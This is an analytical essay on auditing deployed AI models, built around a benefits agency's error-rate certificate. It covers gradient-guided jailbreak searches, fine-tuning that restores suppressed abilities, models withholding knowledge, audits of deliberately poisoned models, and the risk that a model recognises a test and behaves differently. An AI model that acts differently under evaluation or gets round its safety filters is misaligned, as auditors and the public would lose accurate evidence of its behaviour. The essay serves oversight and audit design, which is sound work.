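A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the probability of a chosen bad answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about two million possible one-token replacements. An auditor with only queries has to try them one by one, whereas a single gradient computation ranks them all approximately. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that gradient-guided searches find failures that people would almost never think of. Many of the resulting inputs look like gibberish.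 They hardly matter to the agency, since no citizen will type them, but they matter a great deal when someone seeking weapons advice will paste in anything that works.

Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks that alter the model with attacks that alter only the prompt. Fine-tuning often succeeded at least as well as the prompt attacks, including private ones from the UK AI Security Institute. A model that resists fine-tuning is therefore likely to resist prompt attacks too, so testing with fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of the model's worst behaviour. The results don't show how often ordinary users would see that behaviour.

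Work on bias is closer to the agency's concerns. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adds patterns to the model's internal activity to push it towards a concept. The method often found substantial bias where an ordinary query test found little. An auditor could similarly push the assistant towards "this person is a carer" and see whether its advice changed. The researchers confirmed the bias with a different kind of query test, so queries could reveal it once someone knew what to change, which is mainly what the internal access showed.

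A model's internals can also reveal information missing from its answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied models that withhold information, including one that refuses to admit it knows the user's gender. When it refused, its internal activity contained strong signals for "female".

Other evidence is less favourable to white-box methods. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examined 108 models trained on deliberately poisoned data and tried to find the affected task among 141 candidates. Access to internal states improved neither stage of the audit. The internal signals put the right task in the top three for every model only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which an auditor would rarely have. But the competing method also used more than text. It required next-token probabilities from both the suspect model and its base model, and the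 agency has neither.

In the poisoning experiments, the researchers knew which task they were looking for, so they could count what each method missed. An auditor looking for an unknown fault can't do that, which was also the difficulty with the probe in Srivastava's white-box theorem. A white-box search that finds nothing is useful evidence, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate.

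### Training information and internal tests

Counting wrong answers doesn't show what causes them. If the assistant keeps giving last year's income limit, the cause could be old training data or a search tool that fetches the wrong page. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors what they call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who has seen those results can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. With the training data, an auditor could also settle whether the test questions had leaked into it, since queries can provide only indirect evidence of a leak.

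Cen and Alur cite Facebook's ranking formula, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about it much earlier.

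Cen and Alur nevertheless argue that training information can't establish how the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models. But they think requiring developers to disclose facts about their training data can encourage responsible practices and prevent later harm. For example, a single "knowledge cutoff" date can hide that a model is more up to date on some tasks than others. A model might know this month's election results but still have last year's benefit rates. With more detailed dates, the agency would know which questions to test most heavily.

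Proofs can also cover training, but these are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. It adds up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial numbers rather than measuring a complete training run.

### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues say query access is insufficient for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur call it the necessary minimum. These positions are compatible, and Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, but the two groups disagree about how much more to ask for. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit method meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

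Both papers overstate a point. Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries can't generally guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. That is true of claims about every possible input, but for an average over the agency's log, the main assumption is that the questions were drawn at random, which the auditor can ensure. Cen and Alur write that the results of query audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but they aren't if the model recognises the test or the provider gives the auditor special treatment.

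For reliability claims, Cen and Alur have the better case. An auditor couldn't learn by reading the weights how many of the 80,000 questions in the agency's two-month log the assistant gets wrong. Google was right about average error rates when it told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code, a statement Casper and colleagues criticise. A reliability auditor has more use for real traffic and proof of the model version, and neither requires access to the model's internals.

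The agency's certificate tolerates 2,000 wrong answers a month, but the claim that a model won't help anyone build a weapon can be refuted by a single instance of such help. The inputs that matter for dangerous capabilities come from attackers who search for the worst case, and some of these capabilities may stay hidden until someone fine-tunes the model. Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' paper concerns this kind of failure, for which the case for white-box access is strong. Bias falls between wrong answers and dangerous capabilities, because queries can measure a difference in error rates between two groups but are a poor way to find out whether the model's reasoning relies on group membership.

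Providers' main objection is security. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from a British defence think tank with support from Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and access that continues after the audit ends. They find that developers restrict access because of such concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Deep access also takes up skilled staff. Casper and colleagues note that setting up fine-tuning properly can take weeks or months of testing, so auditors need either the developer's code and settings or a lot of time.

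To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box programs on the provider's servers without copying the weights, develop the tests on a mock model first, or work in a secure room at the company. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. They also argue that rivals may learn more from employees they hire away than from auditors, but admit that some internal outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site testing the best format but not yet feasible.

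*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that query-only methods are becoming more desirable as companies grow more secretive. That is a good reason to improve the methods, but it doesn't make them sufficient. Secrecy also doesn't justify withholding everything in the table. A digest of the weights reveals no trade secrets, and noisy topic counts reveal little about any customer. Log-probabilities are a harder case because detailed outputs may help a rival reconstruct the model's abilities, another risk that Hurel and colleagues list.

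## What laws and agreements let regulators and auditors see

A customer who wants a fixed snapshot or log-probabilities has to negotiate for them, and the provider can refuse. The European Commission can demand far more, including the weights, but only for certain purposes. In the United States, outside testing of the most advanced models depends mostly on voluntary agreements. These rules seem aimed mainly at dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, so they don't always cover what an auditor needs to certify an error rate.

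### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind the agency would buy. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out when the Commission's AI Office may evaluate one of these models, after consulting a board of member states. The office may do so to check that the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered isn't enough. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a panel of scientists has raised an alert. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

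In July 2026 the Commission adopted rules for these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under Article 2, every decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a deadline. The Commission can request ordinary query access, but also source code, weights, the servers that host the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It can request access to everything the provider's own employees can access, and it can set minimum speeds and throughput. The provider must not impose any limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

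The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track or record its access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This protects well against leaked test questions, since a provider can't train on questions it hasn't stored. It does less to prevent special treatment during the test. The request for access has to state its purpose, so the provider knows it is being evaluated and could connect the Commission to a stronger model without logging any questions. To rule that out, the Commission would have to inspect the servers or compare the answers with those an ordinary account gets.

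Only the Commission can use these powers, directly or through independent experts it appoints. The agency can complain to the Commission if it counts as a downstream provider (an organisation that builds its own system on someone else's model), and the Commission must hear its views before closing a case that began with the complaint. But an assistant that gets 6% of benefits questions wrong is very unlikely to be a systemic risk. The evaluation would also cover only the model, and the errors may come from the agency's handbook or search tool.

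It's unclear whether the Commission has used these powers yet. The detailed rules are less than five months old, and Article 92 doesn't require an announcement when an evaluation begins. In urgent cases, the rules let the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious harm.

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

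Outside evaluators can also get access through the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers sign voluntarily. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what this means in practice. Providers have plenty of room to choose, since they can follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach.

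The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 20 eight-hour days, one caseworker could mark about 1,900 answers, three times the 630 that the agency's test needs. In practice, evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Even in a full five-day week, a caseworker could mark only about 480 answers, too few for the test.

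The Code deals with systemic risks, which Charnock and colleagues take to include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. This focus affects which version of the model an evaluator should see. For monitoring after release, signatories have to provide the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their hidden reasoning. Those versions suit an evaluator who wants to know the worst the model could do, but an auditor of the benefits assistant needs the version that citizens use, including its filters.

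### Early access and hired auditors in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI models before release. Newsday reports that the reviews are meant to vet national security risks, can last up to a month, and are voluntary for developers. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts set the review period at 90 days, and the order also encourages early access for some operators of critical infrastructure.

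The framework that puts the order into practice is confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), policy advocates urged the president to publish it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government's testers may see or whether they may publish results.

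Some AI companies already give government testers deeper access voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters to attack, along with design details and known weaknesses. This testing helps find ways around the filters, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

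On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees everyone involved. Because the auditor assesses the controls, it could find that they all work without learning how many benefits questions the model gets wrong.

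The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

On December 3, the six companies agreed to deadlines of December 31, 2026, for hiring their external auditors and January 31, 2027, for having minimum internal standards for the controls in place. The Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House saying that the auditors will "monitor model safety". The reported terms don't specify what access the auditors will get. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is also no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a review of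 its documents.

State laws may eventually go further. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that three states have prepared the way for such audits of the most advanced models. It expects auditors to act like accounting firms and verify safety protocols and legal compliance. In Congress, a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. But Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

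### Access levels AL1 to AL3

With so many different arrangements, the word "audit" says little about what an auditor saw. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which they match to the Code's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". The last column applies them to reliability:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What this adds to a reliability claim |
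|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model before release, read its hidden reasoning, switch filters on and off, and try versions without training to avoid harm | An error rate before launch, for questions the auditor brings |
| AL2 | Also read log-probabilities, control sampling, fine-tune the model and see how its filters respond | Cheaper measures of confidence, and answers that are easier to reproduce |
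| AL3 | Also read and change internal activity, compute gradients and study full internal test reports | Better searches for hidden faults and their causes, but no limit on how often those faults occur |

An auditor needs the same 630 marked answers at every level to certify an average error rate. Deeper access helps with other questions.

The agency's own auditor falls below AL1. Charnock and colleagues place someone who can use only the released product in their lowest category, no external access before deployment. They consider this a poor position because the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do and rate limits may prevent statistically significant results. But the safeguards are part of what the agency wants to test, and 630 questions are too few for rate limits to matter.

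None of the levels includes a sample of real users' questions, and none guarantees that the tested version is the one the provider releases. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change during the 20 business days before release, leaving evaluators with a version too different from the final product. This is a serious weakness for certifying an error rate. A certificate based on AL3 access to a different version is less useful to the agency than one based on ordinary queries to the released version.

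They think AL2 is clearly within companies' reach today. AL3 is more speculative because, they say, no outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box access to a closed model.

### Assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale, whose assurance levels grade how much a reader has to take on trust. If an auditor finds 20 errors in the agency's 630 answers, the binomial calculation gives the same certificate at every assurance level, but the assumptions behind it change.

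AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that relies heavily on information from the company and mostly covers one system. An auditor at this level could say that at most 5% of answers are wrong, provided the company has told the truth about which model it ran. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. For example, the auditor might check the change log against internal records and interview the staff who release updates, which would make a model swap harder to hide.

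AAL-3 and AAL-4 require still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, with continuous checks, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, including special treatment of the test by the provider, which nobody can rule out from queries alone. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, for advanced AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

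A certificate based only on queries probably falls below the lowest level of the scale, because Brundage and colleagues define auditing as work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. That definition seems too strict for a buyer's purposes. The agency can draw its questions at random, have its own caseworkers mark the answers and take the sample from live traffic, all without relying on the provider's word. The definition makes more sense for claims about a company's security or its internal use of AI, where an outsider has nothing to sample.

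Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The agency's certificate similarly lists events that would suspend it.

### What a reliability certificate needs

An auditor of an error rate needs a fixed version, queries that the provider can't recognise, questions from real use, enough throughput and the freedom to publish the result. Existing arrangements provide these very unevenly:

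| Need | European Commission | Evaluators before release | Customers | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Can inspect weights and servers | Yes, but the model may change before launch | Only if the provider promises one | Only if the provider promises one |
| Unrecognised queries | Can have logging switched off, but the provider knows about the evaluation | Usually not, since the provider arranges the access | Yes, by mixing them with ordinary traffic | Partly, through an ordinary account |
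| Questions from real use | Not specifically mentioned | Not included in AL1 to AL3 | Yes, from their own users | No |
| Throughput | Can set a minimum | Depends on the agreement | Can buy it | Can buy it |
| Freedom to publish | Limited by business secrecy | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the contract | Depends on the terms of service |

The accord's auditors aren't in the table because nobody has said what they will get.

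The agency fares well in this comparison, even though it has no special legal right to test the model. It mainly lacks a guaranteed snapshot and permission to publish, and it can ask for both before signing the contract. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get them.

Independent researchers are in the weakest position. A researcher who wants to know how often a consumer chat app gives wrong benefits advice can't see what its users ask, and may have to test the developer interface instead of the app. Neither Article 92 nor the accord gives such a researcher any rights.

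Even the Commission has no clear right to a sample of conversations. Access equal to that of employees could perhaps include logs, but the regulation's examples concern the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The throughput provision is explicit. It hardly matters for a 630-answer test, but it would matter in testing for a very rare failure that software can recognise. Collecting three million answers would take about four days at 500 requests a minute, but about six weeks if the provider allowed only 50.

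Auditors' freedom to publish affects how much a published pass proves, as well as the public's right to know. Suppose a provider whose assistant has an error rate just over 5% hires five auditors who each draw their own sample. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the assistant, the chance that at least one does is 23%, the same buildup of risk that occurs with repeated tests of new versions. If the provider can suppress the failures and publish the pass, the stated 5% chance of error means very little. Recording tests in a public register before they start would make this much harder.

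Current practice allows this kind of selection. Brundage and colleagues say that companies usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The EU's rules also limit publication, because the Commission's experts must protect confidential information and the Commission can't disclose business secrets it obtains for formal proceedings. A provider might argue that an unflattering error rate is a business secret. That argument would be weak if any customer could measure the same rate, but it could still delay publication.

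### Security and cost

Providers have to consider what evaluators learn, as well as the risk that their models will be stolen. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning, or studying the filters closely, can show how to get around the filters. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another, even without meaning to.

They suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of everything an evaluator opens. These precautions take staff time, and longer tests may delay a release. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce the burden, but it would still be heavier for small providers than for OpenAI or Google.

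The security objection is weak against a fixed snapshot or permission to publish an error rate. Cost is a better objection. A provider that keeps an old snapshot running for every customer needs extra servers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing gets more expensive as the level of assurance rises. The agency's test costs about $2,600 in caseworkers' time. Paying for an AAL-2 review of the whole company would make little sense for one contract, but thousands of customers could reasonably rely on the same review.

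### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then report that they work. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. The gap she describes is real, but her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and could well gain business from stricter requirements, which is a reason to look carefully at the accreditation she favours.

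Brundage's many co-authors include people from Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work if audits became routine. The paper states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim. Its proposals would still restrict auditors quite tightly. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

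The EU has gone furthest in writing checks on experts' independence into law. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint someone with such ties. A flat ban would remove many conflicts of interest, but it might also exclude many of the people most experienced in testing these models, since much of that experience comes from working with providers. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

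Affiliations, as well as money, can make people distrust evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could influence which dangers an evaluator looks for, but they are less likely to influence an error rate when the questions are drawn at random and caseworkers mark the answers against published rules.

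An industry body could at least make auditors independent of individual clients. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Member firms fund that authority, so a similar AI body would still depend on the industry, though not on any one company.

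The agency pays for its own test, which removes the provider's influence over the auditor but creates a different conflict of interest. Once the agency has announced a launch date and reassigned its caseworkers, its managers will want the model to pass almost as much as the provider does. The insurer might be better placed to draw the sample because it has to pay for the model's mistakes.
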